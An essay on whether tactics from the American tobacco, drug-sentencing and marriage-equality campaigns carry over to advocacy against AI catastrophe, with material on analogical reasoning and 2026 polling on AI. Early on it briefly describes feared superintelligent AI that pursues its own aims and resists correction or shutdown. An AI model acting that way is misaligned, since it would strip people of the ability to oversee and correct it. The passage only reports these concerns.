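# Do the lessons of the tobacco, sentencing and marriage campaigns apply to AI catastrophe advocacy?

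## What were the three campaigns, and what lessons do AI advocates take from them?

AI catastrophe advocacy is public and political work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its advocates are fairly new to mass politics and often look to older reform movements for guidance. Three American examples are the campaigns for tobacco control, fairer drug sentences and same-sex marriage. Each is roughly a bounded reform campaign, though some fit the label better than others. Such a campaign seeks a specific legal change that an identifiable authority can grant, so everyone can tell when the work is done.

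### Tobacco control, 1964 to 2009

In 1964 about 40 percent of Americans smoked regularly, including in restaurants, on aeroplanes and in hospitals. On 11 January Luther Terry, the Surgeon General (the federal government's leading voice on public health), released a report in which a committee of outside scientists concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. That finding drew on more than 7,000 articles, according to *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* by the CDC, the federal disease-control agency. The manufacturers had been preparing for years. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), their executives met in December 1953 and agreed to found a research body, whose first head publicly doubted the evidence against smoking. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning label on cigarette packs and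 barred the Federal Trade Commission from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years. In a 1966 Harris poll, two years after the report, only 40 percent of respondents recognised smoking as a major cause of lung cancer.

The argument over smoking changed when researchers showed that smoke harmed people who had never chosen it. In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop reported that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and by 1988 more than 300 communities had laws restricting smoking in public. During the 1990s almost every state sued the manufacturers to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years and to give up billboard advertising. That settlement and an earlier one in Minnesota also opened tens of millions of pages of company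 papers to the public. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that existing law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no power over tobacco, so Congress had to grant it. President Barack Obama signed a law on 22 June 2009 that, according to the FDA's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, gave the agency authority over the manufacture, distribution and marketing of tobacco products.

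Koop was an unlikely ally, meaning a supporter whose party, job or past would lead an audience to expect opposition. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president hostile to regulation, had appointed him. Philip Morris USA, the country's largest cigarette maker, was an even less likely ally when it backed the 2009 bill. The Washington Times (2009) called its support unexpected.

### Sentencing reform, 1986 to 2018

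Len Bias, a college basketball star, died of a drug overdose in June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. Early reports wrongly blamed crack cocaine and helped to alarm Congress, which passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act that year. The Act set mandatory minimums, which are sentences that judges may not go below. Dealing five grams of crack brought at least five years in prison, the same minimum as dealing 500 grams of powder cocaine. *The First Step is Actually the Next Step*, a law review article on sentencing reforms, explains that the gap mattered so much because crack was cheaper and more common in Black neighbourhoods, while white users more often bought powder.

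The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, tried for years to undo this 100-to-1 ratio. According to its *Report to the Congress* (2015), the commissioners voted in 1995 to treat the two forms of the drug alike in the guidelines, but Congress overruled them. They issued further reports in 1997, 2002 and 2007. On 3 August 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the five-year threshold for crack to 28 grams, which cut the ratio to 18 to 1. Federal courts sentenced 4,730 crack offenders in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014, though the decline had begun before the law. The First Step Act, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2018, let prisoners sentenced under the old ratio ask for the lower penalty.

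Conservatives did much of the campaigning for sentencing reform. *The Conservative War on Prisons* (Dagan and Teles, 2012) gives a central part to Pat Nolan, who helped pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws as a Republican legislator in California. He then went to prison for racketeering, and after his release ran the policy arm of Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry. Newt Gingrich, who had promised more incarceration in his 1994 election platform, wrote in 2011 that conservatives should lead in fixing the system.

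### Marriage equality, 1993 to 2015

In 1993 the Supreme Court of Hawaii ruled, in *Baehr v. Lewin*, that refusing to let two women marry was sex discrimination. Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution before the couple could marry. In 2000 Vermont created civil unions, which carried the rights of marriage under state law but not the name. Massachusetts's highest court ordered the state to let same-sex couples marry in November 2003, and the first couples received licences on 17 May 2004.

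Opponents then put bans on same-sex marriage on the ballot in state after state, and voters usually passed them, even in California. NCLR, one of the legal groups in the campaign, recalls in *The Freedom to Marry at Ten* that politicians used these votes to bring out their supporters. Yet public support for same-sex marriage rose by about two percentage points a year from 2004 and passed opposition in 2011, according to polling averages cited in Eskridge's *Marriage Equality's Lessons for Social Movements and Constitutional Change* (2021). The number of states allowing same-sex marriage grew from two in January 2009 to thirty-five six years later, many of them under orders from federal courts. On 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Eskridge, a law professor who favoured the change, gives the organisers a good deal of credit, but he also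 lists favourable demographic trends, enormous funding and luck.

His favourite unlikely ally is John Kriesel, a conservative Republican legislator in Minnesota and a combat veteran. Kriesel told his colleagues that he could not deny marriage to a gay Minnesota soldier who had died in combat. Campaigners turned his speech into an advertisement, and in 2012 Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage.

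### Who warns of an AI catastrophe, and what they fear

Engineers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them rule by rule. The resulting systems are so complex that, according to Hiscott (2025) in *Smokescreen*, even their creators cannot follow their inner workings. Today's systems sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend, and AI catastrophe advocates expect that problem to become far more dangerous as the systems grow more capable. They mainly fear that some company will build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and that it will pursue aims its makers never chose. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Some advocates worry more that people will gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Another fear is misuse, for example by someone who wants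 help with a biological weapon.

These are speculative harms, meaning harms that have not yet occurred but that people predict from argument or partial evidence. Calling a harm speculative does not mean that it is unlikely.

Many of the people warning about AI catastrophe are researchers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the earliest writers on the subject, published a book for general readers in 2025. Others work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those who think the technology could kill everyone usually defend helping to build it by arguing that safety research needs access to the newest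 models and that someone careful should be involved.

For most of its history the movement preferred that sort of quiet influence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, calls it the "inside game" and credits it with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a British government institute that tests models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration cancelled the order, and European lawmakers have since delayed and trimmed the Act.

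That record helps explain the growth of campaign groups outside the companies. The best known, PauseAI, wants a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more capable AI. It holds protests, which are often very small, and forbids its members to break the law. In 2025 a handful of activists went further and began hunger strikes. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest he had attended was too easy to ignore.

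Insiders and outsiders do not always trust each other. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad, when all of them are in the same race. From the other side, Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* against building a popular constituency at all. He expects that crude slogans and unworkable proposals would take over such a movement, and that its protesters would embarrass the organisations that policymakers now listen to.

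The public is at least willing to hear AI advocates' case. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress. Campaigners who see such support but very little legislation ask how other movements turned sympathy into law.

### The lessons

Of the three campaigns, AI advocates invoke tobacco most openly. Tegmark pointed the journalist David Sirota to a study that likens technology companies to cigarette makers, and Sirota made that comparison the theme of *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*. Advocates borrow less directly from the sentencing and marriage campaigns, whose methods have become part of the general advice that American campaigners give each other. Four pieces of that advice come up repeatedly.

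One lesson is to recruit messengers from the other side. The marriage campaigners learned to run advertisements in which older, married, heterosexual couples described how they had come to accept a daughter's or a friend's wish to marry. Eskridge thinks these "unexpected messengers" worked because they reassured viewers that same-sex marriage would take nothing from them. He also thinks the most surprising speakers worked best, though this is his impression from watching dozens of the advertisements, not a measured effect. Sentencing reform worked a little differently. Dagan and Teles argue that Nolan and his friends, without ever asking conservatives to move towards the centre, appealed to their existing beliefs that government agencies, including prisons, waste money and that sinners can be redeemed. Democrats, who were terrified of looking soft on crime, could then support reform because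 Republicans already did. New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* uses the word "transpartisan" for such a coalition, whose two sides support the same policy for different reasons.

AI advocates have concluded that they should seek support from both parties. In the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one policy advocate complains that AI safety campaigners between 2022 and 2024 ignored advice to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed. De Simone also wants bipartisan messages. He began his career in environmental policy and does not want AI to divide Americans as climate change has.

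One lesson is to show the people harmed. Smokers could seem to have chosen their risk, but waiters and flight attendants had not chosen to breathe other people's smoke. The U.S. Surgeon General credits the existence of such victims with having "fundamentally altered the discussion about the right to smoke". Gay men and lesbians changed minds by coming out to their families. A third of the Americans who had switched to supporting same-sex marriage by 2013 said that someone close to them had come out. Prison ministries did something similar for inmates, since churchgoers who had met prisoners found it harder to think of them as a category.

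The usual advice for AI advocates is to start with what people already feel. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a hope that concern about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance can lead people to take the larger dangers seriously. Safety campaigners used to fear that these ordinary worries would instead push extinction out of legislation altogether.

One lesson from the marriage campaign is to ask for one clear thing. Evan Wolfson argued for marriage in a law school thesis in 1983, and for the next decade others on his own side disagreed with him. Some thought marriage was a patriarchal institution, and others thought the demand was premature. Wolfson told the gun-control campaigner Igor Volsky, for an article in Common Dreams, that a movement should ask for everything it wants, because asking for half does not get you half. He still accepted partial wins.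 When Vermont offered civil unions in 2000, he accepted them and then began explaining why they were not good enough. Volsky applied the lesson to guns. His own group asks for fewer of them, a demand he thought nobody else was making.

PauseAI has a demand of about the same length, but the wider field does not. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that climate campaigners can disagree about tactics because they share the aim of slowing and reversing global warming. She wondered whether people who worry about AI could ever agree on anything comparable. So far, striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and theorists of superintelligence have little in common except their concern about AI.

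One lesson, from the tobacco campaign, is to bring out what insiders know. In 1994 the heads of seven cigarette companies swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. An employee of a law firm that worked for the industry then released internal papers, and state lawsuits forced out millions more. The papers showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive. A 1997 poll found that 92 percent of Americans believed the companies knew their product caused cancer, whatever they admitted.

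Hiscott sees the same danger in AI, where developers do much of the safety research themselves and have published less of it since 2020. She proposes independent research institutes and a legal duty to report risky behaviour in models. The other common proposal is to protect whistleblowers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that good channels for complaints could also benefit the companies by relieving pressure.

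### Four claimed differences

Sceptics doubt that any of these lessons transfer, because they say the older campaigns had four advantages that AI catastrophe advocates lack. Each claim seems plausible but still has to be tested against what happened.

One difference concerns the opposing camp, the organised people and interests that a campaign must defeat, divide or win over. In the earlier campaigns, everybody knew where a tobacco executive or a law-and-order Republican was supposed to stand. Kriesel's speech was striking because he was a Republican. On AI, the argument goes, party lines are still unsettled, so a supporter from either party surprises nobody and campaigners have no clear place to start looking for unlikely allies.

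The tobacco and marriage campaigns also had identified victims, meaning named people known to have been harmed. A smoker with lung cancer could testify in court, and a couple denied a marriage licence could tell their story on television. Audiences respond to a person more readily than to an estimate. Nobody can yet testify about being harmed by an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. The sceptics add that the people AI has already hurt mostly suffered something else, such as a lost job or a stolen likeness, and that their stories may lead the public to support other remedies.

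The policy ask, meaning the decision a campaign wants a particular authority to take, also looks harder to define for AI. A state either issues marriage licences to two women or it does not. Congress could cut the crack-to-powder cocaine sentencing ratio from 100:1 to 18:1 by changing a few figures in a statute. Advocates of an AI pause would have to specify which companies and countries must stop, who would check, and what would allow them to start again. Many advocates do not want a pause and would settle for compulsory testing or disclosure.

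The last difference is that several leaders of AI companies talk about the danger in public. Cigarette makers denied the danger and called for more research, so a leaked memo could ruin them. Hiscott, who argues strongly for the tobacco comparison, concedes that it fails here. She mentions a cynical explanation, that executives who stress the risk may be presenting themselves as the only people able to manage it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes such talk as a deliberate and "radically new" corporate tactic. If that is right, a public warning from someone who works or has worked in the industry may not expose anything the companies want to hide, and listeners might even take it for advertising.

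## When does a lesson from one campaign carry over to another?

Every lesson that AI advocates take from an older campaign is a claim about cause and effect. Someone who cites Kriesel's speech as proof that unlikely allies are valuable is claiming that the speech won votes in Minnesota and that a similar speech would win votes on another subject. Even if the first claim is true, the second may be false.

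Public policy researchers know this problem well. Tennessee raised children's reading scores by making classes smaller. California copied the policy quickly and on a large scale, and it failed. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) explains that California had to recruit less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other activities that helped children learn. Smaller classes only help if there are enough good teachers and enough rooms. These are supporting conditions, circumstances that had to be present for a tactic to work where it worked.

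Weinberger's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2014), a review of the book in which Cartwright and Hardie set out their method, divides the argument for copying a policy into three premises: the policy worked in the old setting, it can play the same causal role in the new one, and the new setting has the supporting conditions. Weinberger also expresses the role of those conditions as a formula, in which a result Y occurs if and only if BX or Z. Here X is the tactic, B is its supporting conditions, and Z is any other combination of causes that would be enough. Without B, X achieves nothing. But Z can still produce Y, so an AI campaign that lacked everything that helped the tobacco campaign might win in some other way.

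The premise about causal roles is the hardest to check. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme gave poor mothers food and taught them about nutrition, and their children became better nourished. The same programme did nothing in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law usually controls the family's food. Hardie and Cartwright conclude that the programme should have aimed at whoever was in charge of the food, who in Tamil Nadu happened to be the mother. Weinberger objects that this is easy to see only afterwards. "Teach whoever supervises the child" would have described the Indian success equally well but implied a different programme for Bangladesh.

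Kriesel's speech raises the same difficulty. He was a Republican and a combat veteran, and he spoke about a dead soldier. A campaign that wants to repeat his success has to work out which of these persuaded people, and it cannot do so from the speech alone.

### Which differences matter?

Any two campaigns differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't stop a lesson from carrying over. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to tell which ones do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), she required a causal link between the known similarities and the conclusion drawn from them. She also rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack an essential property of the old one. For example, physicists once found it useful to compare heat to a fluid, but on Hesse's view they had to give up the comparison when they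 learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Hesse never defined "essential", and the encyclopedia's main criticism is that what counts as essential depends on what the analogy is for. This means nobody can say in general whether AI is like tobacco. Cigarettes harm people one at a time over decades, whereas an AI catastrophe might harm everybody at once. That difference rules out any plan that depends on calling sick customers as witnesses, but it doesn't affect whether a company's private papers could embarrass it.

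The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published a more practical method in 1986 for officials who draw historical parallels in a crisis. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes it. Officials first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers a parallel, they list its similarities and differences, and May thought they should keep talking until they had at least three of each. They also ask what new evidence would change their minds. John F. Kennedy's advisers did something similar during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They took seriously the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against the strike, and dropped less instructive comparisons with Suez and Berlin.

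A list of differences between campaigns does not show which differences matter, so we also have to ask Hesse's question about causes. For each lesson, this means asking which conditions made the tactic work, and whether AI advocates have them, could create them or could find a substitute. A negative answer is more reliable than a positive one because, as Weinberger points out, a missing condition is a good reason to reject a policy, but finding every known condition in place does not show how well the policy will work.

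### When does an unlikely ally persuade?

The advice to recruit messengers from the other side shows how this works in practice. In the American debate over gun control, police organisations were natural allies of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, until it fought restrictions on plastic guns and on what the press called cop-killer bullets. They then supported the Brady bill of 1993, which required background checks on people buying handguns. Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, quotes an activist who thought the police had got the bill passed. The activist described themselves and other campaigners as "just liberal preachers" whom nobody listened to until a local police officer voiced the same worry.

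The police and Kriesel shared three advantages. Their audience knew which side they normally took, they sacrificed something by speaking out, and the audience could see what to do next. This list is only an inference from a few cases, but it is possible to tell when one of the three is missing.

Surprise depends on what the audience already believes about the speaker. Minnesotans knew what to expect from Kriesel because they knew his party. A legislator whose party has no position on a subject cannot surprise anybody by taking one, and neither can a technical expert whom the public has never heard of. The effect can also wear off, as it would by the time a tenth prominent conservative had come out for shorter sentences. Some listeners may also decide that the speaker has changed sides and stop counting him as one of their own.

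A statement is weaker evidence of sincerity when the speaker risks nothing by making it. The police lost the NRA as a powerful friend, and it went on to attack police organisations. Philip Morris took less of a risk when it backed federal regulation of tobacco in 2009. A suspicious listener could reply that the market leader had the least to fear from rules that also bound its smaller rivals. The company's support may still have been valuable because it divided the industry, but that is different from persuading the public and does not require anyone to find the company sincere.

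Finally, the audience needs something to do. Minnesotans moved by Kriesel could vote against the ban in November, and people who trusted the police could ask their senators to support a particular bill. If a speaker only says he is worried, his listeners can agree and carry on as before. Two unlikely allies who recommend opposite remedies may leave listeners more confused.

Three of the four differences the sceptics raise could therefore weaken this lesson. If party lines are unsettled, listeners could have trouble telling which side a speaker is on. An executive's warning might not harm the company, and a vague policy request would leave listeners with nothing to do. The fourth difference, the shortage of identified victims, matters much less here. Kriesel's speech depended on a named soldier, but Nolan didn't need to name anybody to tell conservatives that prisons wasted money.

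### From tobacco to guns and sugar

Nathanson, a sociologist, wanted to know why the campaign against smoking had gone so much further than the campaign against guns. The two were similar enough to compare. Millions of Americans smoked or owned guns, Hollywood glamorized both, and both movements started in the late 1960s or early 1970s against rich and well-connected opponents. Nathanson interviewed activists, attended their events and read their archives, finishing most of the research by the end of 1996. By then, smoking had fallen substantially from its 1964 level, while the share of adults who personally owned a gun had barely changed.

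She concluded that health movements succeed when both scientists and the public find the threat credible, when many kinds of organisation join, and when political openings come while the opponent is weak. Gun control did worse on all three. Scholars disagreed about whether guns caused deaths, and in a 1993 poll 42 percent of Americans said having a gun made a house safer. Respectable health charities and pushy local groups of non-smokers had complemented each other against tobacco, but the gun control movement was weak locally. The tobacco companies never managed to organise smokers into a convincing movement, whereas the NRA had a large and loyal membership.

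Scientific proof that smoke harmed non-smokers mattered less than one might expect. In 1971, a group of non-smokers in Maryland began describing themselves as victims of other people's smoke. Between 1974 and 1987, the share of Americans who believed that smoking endangered non-smokers rose from 46 to 81 percent, although the Surgeon General's report on the subject did not come out until 1986. Nathanson thinks people demand little proof of a risk that somebody else imposes on them. But it helped the non-smokers greatly that scientists had already shown that cigarettes killed smokers.

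She also denied that the differences between guns and cigarettes were inherent. Both had "histories and cultural baggage", and campaigners had already changed the meaning of the cigarette, which had once been a symbol of independence. If she is right, campaigners can sometimes create a condition that is missing.

Some gun control groups were already copying the tobacco campaign by attacking manufacturers. But the public hardly knew who the gun makers were, because they had let the NRA speak for them. The gun makers had also learned from the cigarette companies' mistakes. A lobbyist for the gun industry told the New York Times that everybody remembered the tobacco executives' denials to Congress, and that gun makers were not going to claim guns were harmless. The gun makers agreed to supply child safety locks instead. A tactic that exploits an opponent's denials is less likely to work on an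 opponent who has seen it before.

Nathanson doubted that attacking the cigarette companies had done much to reduce smoking. The big health charities avoided such attacks until the late 1980s, and the companies' most damaging documents emerged in 1994, after most of the decline that she recorded. She thought people quit because smoking had become socially unacceptable. The documents did make the companies easier to sue. Advocates warning of AI catastrophe who hope for similar documents should therefore be clear about whether they want to win lawsuits or change what the public accepts.

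Her study is limited because it compares only two movements. Tobacco control did better on all of her criteria, so we can't tell from these cases which criterion mattered most. She also admits that activists may not be the reason a given law passed. Their pressure might have led to a restaurant smoking ban, but politicians who wanted the ban might have stirred up the activists, or general anxiety about health might have produced both the activism and the ban.

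Health campaigners have also used taxes, a method from the tobacco campaign, against sugary drinks. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, show how many conditions must hold for such a tax to work. For it to work through price, shoppers must notice the increase and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. If it is instead meant as a warning, as in Barbados, where the government hoped to get this effect by presenting its tax as a health measure, shoppers must care about their health, connect the higher price with the tax and remember what the government told them. In the case the paper discusses, manufacturers also found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not have to raise prices as much.

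Sugar has no good counterpart to secondhand smoke. Once smoke was known to harm bystanders, campaigners could appeal to the old liberal principle that the state may stop people from hurting others. Nathanson thinks the importance of that change is hard to overstate. Drinking lemonade doesn't make people at the next table ill, so the same argument would not justify banning sugar from restaurants, though a tax could still raise the price of sugary drinks.

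### From marriage to guns

Volsky, the gun control campaigner who took Wolfson's advice to ask for everything, borrowed a second idea from the marriage campaign. He argues in Common Dreams that as shootings spread, more families will know somebody who has been shot, and that this could build support for gun control as coming out did for same-sex marriage.

The comparison leaves out a supporting condition, which is that people who know someone affected can tell what would help. When a sister comes out and wants to marry, the remedy is fairly clear, but a shooting can lead one family to want fewer guns and their neighbors to buy a gun. In 1996, after decades of widely reported killings, 41 percent of Americans still told pollsters that a gun made a home safer.

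An earlier gun control campaign also tested Wolfson's advice to make a clear demand. In 1975, the National Coalition to Ban Handguns put in its name an even clearer demand than Volsky's call for fewer guns, which he thought was new. Support for a handgun ban hardly changed between 1980 and 1996, according to polls that Nathanson collected, and in 1990 the group renamed itself the Coalition to Stop Gun Violence. Its failure doesn't prove that clear demands are useless, but it suggests that the marriage campaign needed more than a clear demand. Volsky's article sets out a plan and offers no results as evidence to the contrary.

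### Comparing many movements

Comparing more movements should help to separate general lessons from one movement's luck. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, tried this for the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to new groups, such as farmed animals. He used the institute's five case studies and several by other researchers, including studies of the movements against slavery, abortion and the death penalty. He scored each movement for success and for its use of various tactics, then looked for correlations.

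Harris found that more successful movements tended to put more of their effort into education and changing attitudes, and less into campaigns aimed at companies. He also found that legislators sometimes acted before the public agreed with them, and he saw weak evidence that heavy public attention could make a law harder to pass. He advises new movements to build a credible professional base before they recruit widely. British opponents of slavery did this, starting with a committee led by members of Parliament, while the American Anti-Slavery Society grew quickly but won little until it changed its approach. For AI, following this advice would mean delaying a mass movement, whereas Leicht recommends renouncing one.

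These findings deserve only modest weight. The scores for tactics were Harris's rough impressions. He rated the movements on 43 measures, which makes 903 possible pairs, and at the usual threshold about one unrelated pair in twenty will look significant by chance. He did not test every pair, and he left out some significant correlations that he thought misleading. The link between success and avoiding corporate campaigns may also reflect when the movements took place more than their tactics, since the early opponents of slavery had few large consumer companies to lobby. Harris warns against relying much on any single case. Animal Charity Evaluators, which also advises animal advocates, gave up a similar project, *Social Movement Analysis*, because it no longer met the group's standards.

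The choice of cases is a more basic problem. The Sentience Institute's *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* explains that the institute picked movements that resembled the causes it cares about, although it included some that had achieved little. AI advocates usually look at tobacco, sentencing and marriage because those campaigns won. Anyone who studies only winners will find that they had clear demands and surprising allies, but won't learn how many losers had them too. The handgun coalition had both and lost, and few people now write about it. Studies that treat the campaigns against genetically modified crops or nuclear weapons as models for AI have the same problem.

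Amenta (2010) describes academic research on movements' political effects as mostly case studies of the largest movements, and reports that scholars still disagree about whether movements cause most important political change or hardly any. One way to avoid this bias toward large movements is to choose cases before knowing whether anybody protested. Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet did this with 20 American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects, so they could count the places where no movement appeared. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, McAdam cites the study to warn people who want a recipe that sustained movements are "exceedingly rare" and that few can be steered to success.

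## Is there an opposing camp on AI risk, as there was in the three campaigns?

John Kriesel, a Republican, could surprise Minnesotans by defending same-sex marriage because they knew his party opposed it. Votes in Congress during the older campaigns did not divide that clearly by party, though sceptics of the AI comparison tend to assume that the party lines were clear from the start.

### Party lines in the three campaigns

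In 1996, three years after the Hawaii ruling, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act. It defined marriage in federal law as the union of a man and a woman and let states ignore same-sex marriages from other states. House Democrats supported it by 118 votes to 65 and Senate Democrats by 32 to 14, according to Countable's *On This Date*. Steve Gunderson, an openly gay member of the House, was the only Republican in Congress who voted against it. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, called the Act unnecessary and divisive but signed it 45 days before his re-election.

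Clinton said in 2009 that he was trying to head off a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, and four former senators made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in 2013. BuzzFeed News' *There's No Evidence In Clinton White House Documents For Clintons' Story* disputes that explanation. Whatever their motives were, the camp opposing same-sex marriage in 1996 included most of both parties. By July 2022, House Democrats unanimously supported repealing the Defense of Marriage Act. Axios (2022) counted 13 members who voted for the Act in 1996 and for its repeal in 2022, 11 of them Democrats. The partisan divide that made Kriesel remarkable barely existed when the campaign began, and it appeared because Democrats changed their minds.

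On tobacco, senators often divided by state. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from tobacco-growing Kentucky, opposed Clinton's 1996 attempt to have the FDA curb smoking by children. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wendell Ford Criticized For Remark on Kids' Smoking Issue* (1996) complained about his remark that it was "like calling the FBI for a speeding ticket". The parties were already drifting apart by then. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms* reported that Philip Morris gave the Republican National Committee $338,000 in the first three months of 1995. In 1998 a large anti-smoking bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to survive in the Senate. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* reported that Ford and Charles Robb of Virginia were the only Democrats who voted against ending debate on it.

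A little of the old regional loyalty remained even in 2009. The Senate voted 79 to 17 for the bill that gave the FDA its powers over tobacco, and *FDA regulation of tobacco is about to become law* (2009) names Kay Hagan of North Carolina as the only Democrat who voted against it. She led the opposition with Richard Burr, the state's Republican senator. According to The Washington Times, North Carolina had 12,000 tobacco farms.

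The First Step Act split the Republicans. It passed the Senate by 87 to 12 on 18 December 2018. All twelve opponents were Republicans (Congressional Record, 2018), while 38 other Republicans voted for it. The party was more divided than those figures suggest, because just beforehand 36 Republicans had voted for one of a set of hostile amendments from Tom Cotton and John Kennedy. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, thought the amendments would subvert its purpose.

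Cotton was also opposing a Republican president, since Trump's White House had lobbied for the Act. Its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Conservative Union and the Fraternal Order of Police, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018). An earlier version had passed the House by 360 to 59, and all but two of the votes against it came from Democrats.

Reformers in each campaign could identify their opponents, but party was often a poor guide to who they were. The sceptics treat identifiable opposition and partisan opposition as the same thing. A campaign that wants to divide its opponents only has to know who they are. Even a messenger's support can be surprising because of his job rather than his party, as it was with the police officers who backed the Brady bill.

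### AI in Washington

Like the three campaigns, AI catastrophe advocates have opponents they can name, including the president. But no political party reliably agrees or disagrees with them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first White House. The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was, because a senator could reject the moratorium to protect children, musicians or states' rights without having any opinion about superintelligence. The vote left states free to pass AI laws but did not commit Congress to anything.

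Bannon appeared again on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised in Washington. He followed Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, on to the stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both men said that AI might cause a catastrophe and that a few billionaires had too much power over it. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue.

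Sanders and Bannon differed sharply on what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology, and called for the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party. Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, whereas Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an order from the president. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, observed that the speakers broadly wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones.

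Members of the coalition for shorter sentences supported a single bill for different reasons. Sanders and Bannon, by contrast, share much of their complaint but would struggle to write a law together, and no senator can please both of them on China.

The day before the event, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower work on the most advanced systems, Trump had dismissed existential fears as "a hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said lawmakers might "potentially" have to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on development because the country would "lose the race".

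The president opposes new rules, his former strategist wants them urgently, and the Speaker is somewhere in between. Democrats have been no more united. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described them as "all over the map", though keen to call AI urgent.

### Which party do voters prefer on AI?

Rothschild was reporting a New York Times/Siena poll, released on 15 September 2026, that asked voters which party they trusted more to handle AI. Republicans led by 42 percent to 40, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. They were 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

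A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI. Rasmussen had surveyed 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. A third pollster agreed with Rasmussen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, found that registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42 percent to 29.

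Trump's posts might explain the change, since the Times must have done most of its interviews before he called the danger a hoax and Rasmussen did all of its interviews afterwards. But the pollsters used different samples, and the Times and Quinnipiac polls differed in the Republican share while finding almost the same share for Democrats. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29 percent saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion, compared with 18 percent who chose neither party in the Times poll. If many voters are guessing, a small change in the wording or order of questions could change their answers.

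*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, suggests that many Republicans are undecided about Trump's handling of AI policy. Every Republican in the sample had a view of his performance as president, and 77 percent approved. On AI policy, 40 percent of Republicans approved, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved and only 10 percent were unsure. Democrats seem to have applied their general opinion of Trump to AI, while many Republicans had not yet done so. The parties hardly differed on the underlying question of whether safety or innovation mattered more, with 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans choosing safety.

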